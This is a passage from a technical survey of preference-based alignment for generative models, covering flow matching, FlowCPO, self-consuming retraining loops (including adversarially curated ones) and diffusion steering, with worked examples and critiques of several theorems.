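A map can also attain the lower limit without improving the base distribution. Suppose that outputs are spread evenly over a disc and that those further right are better. Rotating the disc by half a turn carries the losers exactly to the winners but leaves the base distribution unchanged. Flow matching would not learn this rotation, because every displacement it averages points to the right. Its guarantee of improvement here depends on the paths it learns, since knowing only that the losers end up as winners is not enough to guarantee improvement.

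With noisy raters, even dominance can fail. Suppose the outputs fall into three groups, A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A always loses to the other two, and C beats B 60% of the time. Then A makes up 19% of losers, and C makes up 12.6% of winners. A map from losers to winners could draw all of C's 12.6% from A and send the losers in C to B. Applied to base samples, this map would send 12.6/19 of A's probability to C and nothing from the other groups. The probability of C, the best group, would fall from 0.10 to 0.066, even though the map turns the distribution of losers exactly into that of winners.

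### Experiments on reviews and simulated robots

Kim and colleagues tested the method on text by making film reviews more positive. Their base model was GPT-2, fine-tuned on reviews from the IMDB website. They converted each review to a vector of 1,024 numbers, moved the vector along the flow and decoded it back into text. The flow network had 1.5 million parameters, about 1.2% as many as GPT-2. A sentiment classifier chose the winner of each training pair and also scored the results, averaged over 100 generated reviews:

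| Starting model | No flow | One pass | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.36 | 0.64 | 2.75 |
| Base model after PPO training | 2.02 | 2.18 | 2.79 |

Theorem 4.1 does not cover this experiment, because the training pairs were randomly chosen IMDB reviews, not samples from the base model. Kim and colleagues also state a convergence theorem for a repeated procedure, but that procedure collects new comparisons after each round, while the five passes here reapplied one learned flow. A large gain from these passes is still unsurprising, since in the one-dimensional example three passes of $\phi$ move an output from the 10th percentile to the 98th.

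GPT-4 judged the five-pass reviews more positive than PPO's in 85% of comparisons, while single-pass reviews won only 2%. PPO with one added pass won 99% of comparisons with PPO alone, although its average score was only 0.16 higher. This suggests that GPT-4 compared each review with the version before the pass, so a small but consistent gain would be enough to win nearly every time. Both the classifier and GPT-4 judged only sentiment, so the results do not show whether the altered reviews remained fluent or kept their original content.

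The robot experiments match the theory more closely. Kim and colleagues used 12 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded movements, covering four simulated robots at three levels of data quality. The base policy imitated the recordings. For each dataset, they sampled 1,000 pairs of ten-step movements from this policy and labelled the one with the higher true reward in each pair as preferred. The average normalised return was 59.97 for the base policy, 62.49 after DPO and 63.10 with the flow. A new model trained only on the preferred movements reached 35.97. The flow's lead over DPO is small compared with the variation between training runs on some datasets. On the expert data, where the base policy was already close to optimal, DPO averaged 111.75 and the flow 110.58.

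For one robot, Walker2d, they tested the source mismatch directly by using the true reward to pick losing samples as starting points. They also tried taking the better of two base samples without any flow.

| Walker2d data | Base | Flow from base samples | Flow from losers | Better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.47 | 1.77 | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Medium | 60.35 | 72.59 | 80.58 | 76.27 |
| Expert | 108.62 | 108.38 | 109.19 | 109.08 |
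| Average | 56.81 | 60.91 | 63.93 | 62.43 |

Kim and colleagues take the third column's lead over the fourth as evidence that a flow can align a model better than search. In theory the two methods should perform equally, since the flow's target is the distribution of the better of two samples. Each difference is smaller than a standard deviation across the five training runs (8.0 for the better of two on the medium data), so the results are consistent with no real advantage.

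Starting from base samples did worse than starting from losers on all three datasets, whereas the exact flow in one dimension overshoots. Imperfect training is a likely reason. Good outputs rarely lose, so the training data contains few examples of where to move them. The best 10% of base outputs in the one-dimensional case make up only 1% of losers. Kim and colleagues give the same explanation for the flow's weak results on expert data.

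### Training the generator from noise

An ordinary flow model generates outputs by moving random noise toward data. If preferences change this flow instead of adding a second one, training and generation start from the same noise, which removes the source mismatch. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for image generators. It converts each image's reward to a number $r$ between 0 and 1 and defines a positive distribution proportional to $r\,p_0$ and a negative one proportional to $(1-r)\,p_0$. If $r = b$, these are the winners' and losers' distributions.

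Let $g$, $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the velocity fields that generate the base, positive and negative distributions from noise. At any partly noised image, let $\alpha$ be the probability that it came from the positive distribution. The base velocity is then the average $g = \alpha g^+ + (1-\alpha)g^-$, and rearranging gives the first theorem of Zheng and colleagues:

$$\Delta = \alpha\,(g^+ - g) = (1-\alpha)\,(g - g^-).$$

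Moving toward the positive velocity and moving away from the negative one are therefore the same direction, so rejected images also carry information about how to improve. Their second theorem concerns a regression loss that trains on both kinds of image. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, its minimiser is $g + (2/c)\Delta$, where $c$ is a constant that the developer chooses. (They write β for $c$, which is unrelated to the KL coefficient.)

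*MeanFlowNFT* (2026), which extends the method to generators that predict average velocities, notes that the minimiser equals $g^+$ when $c = 2\alpha$. The generator then produces the positive distribution, whose average reward is at least the base model's. But $\alpha$ varies between images and as the noise is removed. If $r = b$, $\alpha$ starts at one half for pure noise and ends at $b(y)$ for the finished image. A constant $c$ can't match $2\alpha$ throughout, so the theorem gives a direction of improvement but doesn't guarantee which distribution a full training run will produce.

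Zheng and colleagues trained the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and raised its score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps. FlowGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. Training only on positive images led to collapse.

### FlowCPO and fixed preference data

DiffusionNFT needs new images from the current model throughout training. *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adapts DiffusionNFT's loss to a fixed set of preferred and rejected images and proves three results about objectives and losses.

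Their first theorem assumes that an output is preferred with a probability that is a logistic function of its reward. The reward is then proportional to $\log(p_+/p_-)$ plus a constant, where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the preferred and rejected distributions. Maximising the average reward of a model $q$ is therefore equivalent to minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_+) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_-).$$

This expression requires samples from $q$, which changes during training. To use fixed data, Han and colleagues reverse the divergences and add them, which gives a different objective:

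$$\mathrm{KL}(p_+\,\|\,q^+) + \omega\,\mathrm{KL}(p_-\,\|\,q^-), \qquad \omega \ge 0.$$

Here $q^+$ is the distribution generated by the velocity field $g_{\mathrm{old}} + c\,(g_\theta - g_{\mathrm{old}})$, and $q^-$ is the distribution generated by $g_{\mathrm{old}} - c\,(g_\theta - g_{\mathrm{old}})$. The model being trained has the velocity field $g_\theta$, and $g_{\mathrm{old}}$ is a running average of its recent versions. The first theorem's equivalence with average reward does not hold for this new objective.

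The second theorem bounds the new objective by a flow-matching loss plus a constant. It assumes straight-line interpolation between data and noise, uniform bounds on the velocity field and its derivatives, and a well-behaved gradient for the log-density of the data. A low loss then limits how large the divergences can be, but the constant can be large and does not vanish at the optimum, so the divergences need not decrease when the loss does.

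The two branches also constrain each other, because their velocities always average to $g_{\mathrm{old}}$. When $g_{\mathrm{old}}$ is still the base model's field, the identity from DiffusionNFT implies that both branches can match their targets at a point only if $\alpha = \tfrac12$ or $g^+ = g^-$ there. Han and colleagues therefore state the match under the condition that both fields can reach their targets.

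Han and colleagues' third result compares FlowCPO's loss with that of a simplified version of FlowDPO, which adapts DPO to flow models. The simplified version subtracts the prediction error on rejected images, so training can lower the loss without limit by making those predictions worse. FlowCPO adds two squared errors, so its loss cannot fall below zero. This removes one cause of instability, but training still diverged when rejected images had ten times the weight of preferred ones.

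They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and averaged the results over five runs. With pairs generated by the base model itself, FlowCPO scored 0.84 on GenEval and 0.87 on a test of rendering text in images, compared with 0.81 and 0.74 for FlowDPO at the same sampling setting. With pairs from other image models, the best GenEval scores were 0.70 for FlowCPO and 0.68 for training on preferred images alone, but the latter did better on several measures of human preference. The theory assumes that winners and losers are drawn from $p_0$, which no longer holds for pairs from other models.

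### Other ways to match the source

*Fisher Decorator* (2026) also moves finished outputs, but it defines the map on the base policy's own samples, so training and generation start from the same distribution. The map adds a displacement to each robot action, learned by optimising a reward instead of matching preferred outputs. The paper's main theorem relates this map to the new policy's KL divergence from the base.

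*Tilted Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (2026) also preserves the source distribution. A Schrödinger bridge is the random process closest in KL divergence to a reference process among those with given starting and final distributions. The paper proves that if a pretrained bridge is exact and the reward is differentiable, solving an optimal control problem yields a new bridge with the same starting distribution and an exponentially tilted final distribution. Users can adjust the strength of the tilt by scaling the reward, which preference flow matching does not allow.

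Researchers have also moved samples from worse to better distributions for purposes other than aligning finished outputs. *ROOT* (2025) learns to translate low-value designs into high-value ones, and *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses a Schrödinger bridge to move a model's internal activations from an undesired distribution to a desired one. The similarly named *PreferenceFlow* (2026) instead learns a preference score from human corrections of a robot and uses the score's gradient to guide a frozen policy while it is still generating an action.

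## Repeating selection and retraining

A developer can make the gain from selection permanent by training the next model on the selected outputs, then repeating the process. This loop can also run without anyone planning it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four images per request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. The JourneyDB dataset collects these enlarged images, and later models may train on them.

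### How the loop changes the model

Let $p_t$ be the model after $t$ rounds. In each round, a rater sees $K$ independent draws and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{s(y)}$, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. This is soft best-of-$K$ at tilt strength 1. If retraining reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly, then

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,H_t(y), \qquad H_t(y) = \mathbb{E}_{Y_j\sim p_t}\!\left[\frac{K e^{s(y)}}{e^{s(y)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}e^{s(Y_j)}}\right].$$

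The multiplier $H_t$ rises with the score, so each round tilts the previous model, and each model dominates the one before.

Ferbach and colleagues measure progress by the average of $W = e^{s}$. If the $K$ draws have weights $W_1,\dots,W_K$, the expected weight of the pick exceeds their plain average by

$$\frac{\sum_i W_i^2}{\sum_i W_i} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i W_i = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(W_i-W_j)^2}{K\sum_i W_i}.$$

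No weight exceeds $e^{M}$, where $M$ is the highest score that the base model can reach. The denominator is therefore at most $K^2e^{M}$, and each squared difference averages twice the variance of $W$. This gives their Lemma 2.2:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{s}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{s}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^{s})}{e^{M}}.$$

In the four-output example, one round of pairwise choices ($K=2$) raises the average weight from 3.43 to 4.68. The lemma guarantees a gain of 0.48, and the actual gain is 1.26.

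The average weight converges to its maximum, $e^M$. Outputs scoring close to $M$ never lose probability as a group, so while the average is below $e^M$ by some fixed margin, the variance stays above some positive value. Each round then raises the average by at least a fixed amount, which can happen only finitely many times because the average cannot exceed $e^M$. If the base model gives the top set $T$ positive probability, the loop also converges to the base model restricted to $T$. Ferbach and colleagues prove this by showing that the KL divergence of $p_t$ from that limit, which equals $-\log p_t(T)$, goes to zero.

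In the limit of large $K$, each round is an exponential tilt of strength 1, so after $t$ rounds the model is

$$p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{t\,s(y)}.$$

This is the maximiser of the KL-regularised objective with $\beta = 1/t$. Nobody in the loop computes a penalty or fits a reward model, yet the number of rounds plays the part of the KL coefficient. With pairwise choices, progress is slower:

| Rounds | Average score, $K=2$ | Probability of D, $K=2$ | Average score, large $K$ | Probability of D, large $K$ |
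|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.050 | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 1.049 | 0.088 | 1.763 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 1.396 | 0.147 | 2.546 | 0.649 |
| 3 | 1.753 | 0.233 | 2.843 | 0.858 |
| 5 | 2.348 | 0.476 | 2.980 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 2.937 | 0.937 | 3.000 | 1.000 |

One reason is that $H_t$ is always below $K$, so a pairwise round can at most double any output's probability. An output that the base model produces once in a million draws needs at least 19 rounds to reach a probability of one half, because 18 doublings multiply its probability by only about 262,000. With four candidates per choice, the minimum is 10 rounds. Even if raters always pick the rare output when they see it, pairwise selection takes 20 rounds, because some comparisons contain it twice. For such decisive raters, $t$ pairwise rounds give exactly the distribution of best-of-$2^t$, but the retrained model needs only one draw per answer.

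### What the theorems assume

The convergence theorem requires bounded scores and a base model that sometimes reaches the maximum. Without an upper bound, a large-$K$ loop can break down after a few rounds. For example, if base scores follow an exponential distribution with rate 2.5, each round lowers the rate by 1. The first two rounds work, but the third would require normalising an infinite total. If scores are bounded but the base model never reaches the maximum, the average weight still converges, though the model has no limiting distribution of the kind in the theorem.

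Exact retraining is a much stronger assumption because it requires unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. In practice, a round of 50,000 draws has a 5% chance of containing a given one-in-a-million output. If the model completely loses a good output, later selection cannot restore it. Any distribution whose outputs all have the same score is a fixed point of the loop, so a model that always produces C will keep doing so, even though D is better.

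Ferbach and colleagues ran ten rounds of selection and retraining on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and retrained the model on 2,500 selected ones. When the score was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes, as the theory predicts. They then scored images by the classifier's confidence in whichever class it found most likely. This score was not meant to favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and selection amplified that bias. The class proportions became steadily more unequal as the average score rose.

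### Mixing in reference data

Developers can slow the collapse by adding data from a fixed reference distribution in every round. Let $\eta$ be the share of selected outputs in the training data, and let the reference be the base model:

$$p_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta)\,p_0(y) + \eta\,p_t(y)\,H_t(y).$$

(Ferbach and colleagues write the ratio $\eta/(1-\eta)$ as λ, which is unrelated to the tilt strength here.) They prove that from the first round on,

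$$\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{s}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{s}] + \eta(1-\eta)^2\,\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(e^{s})}{e^{M}}.$$

If $\eta < 1/K$, they also bound the distance from the base:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_0) \le \log\frac{1-\eta}{1-K\eta}.$$

The average score therefore improves while movement away from the base stays limited, as under the KL-regularised objective. But the loop no longer concentrates all probability on the top set, because every output keeps at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of its base probability.

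With pairwise choices and $\eta = 1/4$, the four-output model settles at an average score of 0.86, only slightly above the base model's 0.75. It still produces A 45% of the time. Its divergence from the base is 0.007, far below the bound of 0.405. With $\eta = 0.9$, the average score settles at 2.70 and the model produces D 86% of the time, but the divergence theorem no longer applies.

On CIFAR-10, Ferbach and colleagues repeated the confidence experiment with one third of the data selected. The classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average score rose and then levelled off. With that share of selected data, the divergence bound covers only choices between two images. The experiment kept one generated image in twenty, which suggests choices among more than two, so the observed stability probably goes beyond the theorem's guarantee.

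### Does the output that beats the base model always win?

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* makes a stronger claim about repeated pairwise selection. In the iterative version of its method, a developer collects new comparisons from the latest model, trains a new flow and repeats. The paper claims in Theorem 4.2 that the models converge to a uniform distribution over the outputs with the highest $b(y)$, the probability of beating a draw from the original base model. The theorem does not assume that a score explains the preferences.

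To test this, write $m(y,z) = 2P(y\succ z) - 1$ for the margin by which raters prefer $y$ to $z$. If each flow reaches its target exactly, one round gives

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\Bigl(1 + \sum_z p_t(z)\,m(y,z)\Bigr).$$

If raters are indifferent between all outputs, every margin is zero and the model never changes. A model that starts with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 keeps them, but the theorem predicts one third each because all three outputs have the same $b$. More generally, outputs that raters treat identically always have the same multiplier, so the ratios between their probabilities stay as they were in the base model.

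The second problem is more serious, because it affects which outputs survive. Suppose the three outputs are rock, paper and scissors, and raters follow the rules of the game. Paper wins most often against the base probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with $b = 0.65$, so the theorem predicts convergence to paper.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.390 | 0.160 |
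| 2 | 0.347 | 0.503 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.128 | 0.632 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 0.062 | 0.403 | 0.535 |
| 8 | 0.106 | 0.075 | 0.819 |
| 10 | 0.327 | 0.008 | 0.664 |

Paper's success makes scissors more valuable, and scissors takes the lead in round 6. Rock returns to first place in round 11.

A short argument proves that the model never settles. Let the shares of rock, paper and scissors be $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Their multipliers are $1+x_3-x_2$, $1+x_1-x_3$ and $1+x_2-x_1$, which sum to 3. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means,

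$$(1+x_3-x_2)(1+x_1-x_3)(1+x_2-x_1) \le \left(\frac{3}{3}\right)^3 = 1.$$

The product $x_1x_2x_3$ therefore never rises, and it falls unless all three shares are equal. In the example, it starts at 0.03 and is below 0.002 after ten rounds.

The model could converge only to a fixed point, and the only fixed points are equal shares and the three models that always produce a single output. Equal shares have a product of 1/27, or about 0.037, which the model can't reach from a starting product of 0.03. It can't converge to paper alone either, because once paper was dominant, scissors would nearly double its share in every round. The same argument rules out rock alone and scissors alone. Weaker cyclic majorities, such as the two-to-one votes of the three raters discussed earlier, shrink the differences between the multipliers but leave their sum at 3, so the proof still holds.

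The theorem can fail even without a cycle. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 60% of the time, Y beats Z 90% of the time, and the base probabilities of X, Y and Z are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Y has the highest $b$, at 0.81 compared with 0.59 for X, because it usually beats Z, the most common output. Y's share peaks at 67% after seven rounds. By then Z has almost disappeared, and X's share keeps growing relative to Y's, overtaking it in round 12 and eventually approaching 100%.

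The error appears in equation (30) of the proof, which states that when two outputs are drawn independently from the limiting distribution $p^*$, the average probability that the first beats the second is 1. But $P(y\succ z)$ and $P(z\succ y)$ add up to 1, and swapping the two draws doesn't change their distribution, so the average is 1/2 for every distribution. The equation therefore cannot identify the limit. The proof also relies on the limit being a fixed point, but every model that always produces the same output is a fixed point, even if that output is the worst one.

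A common ordering of the outputs restores convergence. Suppose there are finitely many outputs and that raters treat all members of the top set $T$ alike, preferring each of them to every other output by a margin of at least $\varepsilon > 0$. Let $x_t$ be the probability of $T$ after $t$ rounds. The update gives

$$x_{t+1} \ge x_t\bigl(1+\varepsilon(1-x_t)\bigr), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-x_{t+1} \le (1-x_t)(1-\varepsilon x_t).$$

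If $x_0$ is positive, $x_t$ rises to 1, and the probability outside $T$ eventually shrinks by a nearly constant factor each round. The limit is the base model restricted to $T$, with the relative probabilities of outputs in $T$ unchanged. Any Bradley–Terry model over finitely many outputs meets the top-set condition. In the four-output example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.46. The condition also covers X above, since an output that beats every rival by majority forms a top set by itself.

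One experiment in the flow-matching paper comes close to this favourable case. The base model generated images of requested handwritten digits, and a classifier's probability for the requested digit determined the preferences. After two rounds of the iterative method, the images matched the preferences almost completely.

### Raters who sabotage the loop

The convergence results assume that the same preferences guide every choice. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to make bad choices on a competitor's platform. A fraction $\phi$ of choices then follows a different score, $\tilde s$. For large $K$, their update implies that the average weight changes in one round by

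$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{s})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{s}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e^{s},e^{\tilde s})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde s}]},$$

with all averages taken under $p_t$. If the two weights are positively correlated, the average still rises. A negative correlation lowers it only when the second term outweighs the first. (The version that Wei and Zhang state for finite $K$ puts the smallest adversarial weight under the covariance, which can overstate the guaranteed gain when the covariance is positive.)

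An early gain does not guarantee that retraining converges to a good model. Suppose the adversaries reverse the scores, so that $\tilde s = -s$. In the four-output example with large $K$, the first round raises the average weight as long as fewer than 75% of choices are adversarial. But once D dominates, each adversarial choice strongly promotes the few remaining copies of A. The model can then stay at D only if adversaries make fewer than 4.7% of choices. This threshold is 27% with four candidates and 50% with two. Larger choice sets speed up honest selection, but they also make it easier to sabotage because an adversary is more likely to find a bad output to select.

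Wei and Zhang tested attacks on CIFAR-10, scoring the classes from 10 for the first down to 1 for the last. After one round, the average score was 6.36 with honest selection and between 5.47 and 5.65 when attackers flipped the labels of 20% of the pairs. Equal class proportions would give 5.5, so the attacks cancelled most or all of the first round's gain. Over more rounds, flips chosen by gradient descent kept lowering the average until the model mostly produced the least preferred classes. Random flips did less damage, and their effects varied greatly between runs. Adding real images moved the model back toward the original class proportions, but not toward what users preferred.

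The attacker in these experiments can collect honest preferences from its own users and knows what share of its flips will succeed. Wei and Zhang acknowledge that a real attacker may not know this share.

### Two selectors with different preferences

Honest selectors can also disagree. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, model a loop in which an Owner selects training data and the Public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share. They state three results about the limit:

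| Outputs that each side likes best | Claimed limit |
|---|---|
| The same for both | The base model restricted to them |
| Overlapping | The base model restricted to the overlap |
| No overlap | Those of the Owner's favourites that the Public likes most |

The last result gives the Owner most of the power, but it depends on how the Public's choices return to the model. In the paper's idealised equations, the next model is the Owner's selection from the current one, so the Public has no effect on it at all. If each round instead starts from the outputs that the Public has kept, the two selections multiply. For large choice sets,

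$$p_t(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{t\,(s_O(y)+s_P(y))},$$

where $s_O$ and $s_P$ are the two scores. The limit then contains the outputs with the highest total. This agrees with the first two rows of the table, but without an overlap it can favour a compromise. An output that scores 2 with both sides, for example, displaces one that scores 3 with the Owner and 0 with the Public.

The experiments do not settle the question. In a simulation with two separate circles of preferred points, the model ended up in the part of the Owner's circle that the Public liked most. Those points and their mirror image in the Public's circle tie for the highest total score. In a test with GPT-2, the selectors preferred different sentence lengths, and the model ended up producing sentences of about four words. The paper gives the Owner's preferred range as 1–3 words in its description of the test but 3–4 words in the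 caption to the results. Four words is a compromise if the first range is correct, but it is the Owner's choice if the second is.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that, if the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of this kind can keep both the outputs that only the Owner likes best and those that only the Public likes best, give both sides equal influence, and reach a limit that does not depend on the starting model. Their own three results imply more, since in each case at least one of the two groups of outputs disappears. The three-way conflict does arise under the multiplied version. If one output scores 1 with the Owner and 0 with the Public, and another has the reverse scores, both survive and both sides have equal influence, but the outputs' proportions remain those of the base model. The theorem covers only loops in which selected outputs eventually outweigh the original data almost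 entirely. Including a fixed share of reference data would preserve every output of the base model.

### Preferences that follow the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop the assumption that preferences stay fixed. They describe each output by a vector $f(y)$ of length 1 and the users' taste by a vector $w_t$. The score is the inner product of the two, so it is highest when an output points in the same direction as the users' taste. After each round, taste moves part of the way toward the average output:

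$$w_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,w_t + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[f(y)], \qquad 0<\alpha\le 1.$$

(The paper uses β for $\alpha$.) Without reference data, the loop can end with the model producing only one output $y$, whichever output that is. Users' taste then moves to $f(y)$, and $y$ has the highest possible score of 1. This holds even for the output that users originally disliked most, so a high final score does not show that the loop served their original preferences.

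Wei and colleagues prove that an output takes over if it starts with a sufficient advantage in both the model and the users' taste, but the required advantage is large. If the outputs' vectors are at right angles to each other and each choice is as sharp as in the earlier examples, then with pairwise choices the output must already have more than 95% of the probability, and taste must lie within 0.25 of the output's vector. The theorem therefore shows that near-monopolies persist, but not that small initial leads grow into monopolies.

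Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the model and the users' taste instead converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point, because each round brings any two possible states closer together. Their bound on the selection step allows it to magnify differences between models by a factor of up to $2e^{2}(2+e^{2}) \approx 139$ at the same sharpness. This bound alone therefore guarantees convergence only when selected outputs make up at most 0.7% of the training data. The bound is a worst case, and convergence may well hold at much higher shares, as it does for fixed preferences in the example with $\eta = 1/4$.

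### Loops that measure outcomes

Some tasks allow developers to measure how well an output works instead of asking people to choose. A robot's movement covers a certain distance, and a designed material has a certain strength. Reward-weighted regression can use such measurements as its weights, provided that none is negative. If $u(y)$ is the average outcome of output $y$, exact retraining gives

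$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\,u(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[u]}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p_t(y)\propto p_0(y)\,u(y)^t.$$

This is an exponential tilt by $\log u$ with strength $t$. The concentration theorem applies if the best average outcome is positive and the base model can reach it. The model then converges to the base model restricted to the outputs with the highest average outcome. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* proves convergence in reinforcement learning, where the outcome can depend on a series of decisions.

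With linear weights, random measurement errors do not change the limit, because retraining on unlimited data averages them out. With exponential weights, they can change it. Suppose one output always yields a measurement of 1.2 and another yields 0 or 2 with equal probability. Linear weighting favours the first, whose average is higher. Exponential weighting gives each measurement $u$ the weight $e^u$, so the average weights are 3.32 and 4.19, and the loop favours the second.

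Linear weights have their own weakness, since how quickly the best output comes to dominate depends on where the scale begins. With weights equal to the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, D's probability reaches 95% after ten rounds. If 10 is added to every score, D is still the best output, but its probability after ten rounds is only 24%.

When each measurement is expensive, developers need to reuse old results. Oliveira, Steinberg and Bonilla (2025), in *Generative Bayesian Optimization*, adapt generative models to Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best design with few measurements. Each round trains a model on all the results so far, samples a batch of new designs from it, measures them and adds the results to the data. The target distribution in round $t$ is

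$$p_t^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\,a_t(y),$$

where $a_t(y)$ is the expected usefulness of measuring $y$. It may be the probability that the result exceeds a threshold, the expected amount by which it does so, or simply the expected result. Oliveira and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the models come ever closer to an optimal target.

Each target tilts the original $p_0$, whereas the retraining loops above tilt the latest model. Repetition alone therefore does not strengthen the tilt, and reaching the target does not ensure that the model samples the best designs. In the four-output example with exact measurements and a threshold of 2, the target produces C 75% of the time and D 25%. More rounds at the same threshold do not change this, but raising the threshold to 3 leaves only D. If the measurements have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the other outputs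 sometimes appear to pass, so the target produces D only 44% of the time even at a threshold of 3.

Oliveira and colleagues offer two ways to train the model. One weights each design by its measured usefulness, as reward-weighted regression does. The other turns the measurements into pairwise comparisons and applies the DPO loss. As they point out, this loss uses only the sign of each difference, so it treats a design that always wins by 0.1 the same as one that always wins by 10.

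Measurement errors can also reverse a comparison. For this case, they adopt a correction by Chowdhury and colleagues that assumes a known probability $\rho < 1/2$ of reversal. If $\ell_+$ is the loss for the observed winner and $\ell_-$ is the loss with winner and loser exchanged, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell_+ - \rho\,\ell_-}{1-2\rho}.$$

Averaged over random reversals, this equals the loss on error-free comparisons. But reversals are more common between designs of similar quality, so a single value of $\rho$ is only an approximation. Error-free comparisons also restore DPO's tendency to tilt without limit when one output always wins.

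## Steering diffusion and flow models toward a reweighted target

Diffusion and flow models turn random noise into an output over many small steps. Lai and colleagues describe this as coarse-to-fine refinement, in which broad structure appears before detail. Preference flow matching keeps this process unchanged and moves its finished outputs. The methods below change the process so that its outputs follow the exponential tilt $p_\lambda$. Changing only the last few steps would not be enough, because most of the output is already fixed by then. The methods must also adjust the probabilities at every earlier step, according to what each unfinished state is likely to become.

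### The exact correction

Let $z$ be standard Gaussian noise and $y$ an independent draw from the base model. A common path between them is

$$y_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,y,$$

which is pure noise at $t=0$ and a finished output at $t=1$. Write $\pi_t$ for the density of $y_t$. As with preference flow matching, points that move with the average velocity $g_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[y - z \mid y_t = x]$ have this density at every time.

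Now suppose that the outputs came from $p_\lambda$ instead. Let $k_t(x \mid y)$ be the density of reaching state $x$ by adding noise to output $y$. The density at time $t$ becomes

$$\pi_t^\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}\int p_0(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}\,k_t(x\mid y)\,dy = \frac{\pi_t(x)\,h_t(x)}{Z(\lambda)}, \qquad h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda s(y)} \mid y_t = x\bigr].$$

The second equality holds because $p_0(y)\,k_t(x\mid y)/\pi_t(x)$ is the conditional density of $y$ given $y_t = x$. The function $h_t$ is Doob's h-function, the average weight of all outputs whose noised version could be $x$. A deterministic flow starting from $x$ would reach only one of these outputs.

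To turn this into a change of velocity, we need the average noise in state $x$, which is $-(1-t)\nabla\log\pi_t(x)$ by a standard result called Tweedie's formula. (Papers on diffusion call $\nabla\log\pi_t$ the score function, which is unrelated to $s$.) Substituting it into the definition of $g_t$ gives $g_t(x) = \frac{x}{t} + \frac{1-t}{t}\nabla\log\pi_t(x)$, and therefore

$$g_t^\lambda(x) = g_t(x) + \frac{1-t}{t}\,\nabla \log h_t(x).$$

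At $t=0$ the state carries no information about the output, so $h_0$ equals $Z(\lambda)$ everywhere and the starting noise needs no reweighting.

$h_t$ averages weights rather than scores, and the two averages can rank states differently. Suppose that one unfinished state becomes A with probability 0.9 and D with probability 0.1, while another always becomes B. At $\lambda=1$, the first state's average weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20.09 = 2.91, and the second's is 2.72. The exact correction therefore slightly favours the first state, although its average score is 0.3 and the second's is 1.

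### A Gaussian example

If the base model produces a single number $y$, normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and the score is $y$ itself, then the tilted density is proportional to $\exp\bigl(-(y-m)^2/2v + \lambda y\bigr)$. Completing the square gives a normal distribution with mean $m + \lambda v$ and variance $v$. For example, with $m=0$, $v=4$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the mean moves to 2 and the variance stays at 4.

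The correction can be computed at every step. Write $V_t = (1-t)^2 + t^2v$ for the variance of $y_t$. Given $y_t = x$, the output is normal with mean and variance

$$\mu_t(x) = m + \frac{tv}{V_t}(x - tm), \qquad v_t = \frac{v(1-t)^2}{V_t}.$$

So $\log h_t(x) = \lambda\mu_t(x) + \lambda^2 v_t/2$, and the added velocity is $\lambda v(1-t)/V_t$ for every $x$. All paths therefore shift by the same amount, $t\lambda v$ at time $t$, which is why the mean shifts and the spread does not change.

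### What happens when a few samples stand in for the average

For an image generator, nobody can compute $h_t$ exactly. Most practical methods use a plug-in estimate, which is the average weight of a small number $k$ of possible outputs drawn given the current state. Diffusion posterior sampling, a version that needs less computation, scores the single average output that the model predicts. Both take the gradient of the score and need no retraining.

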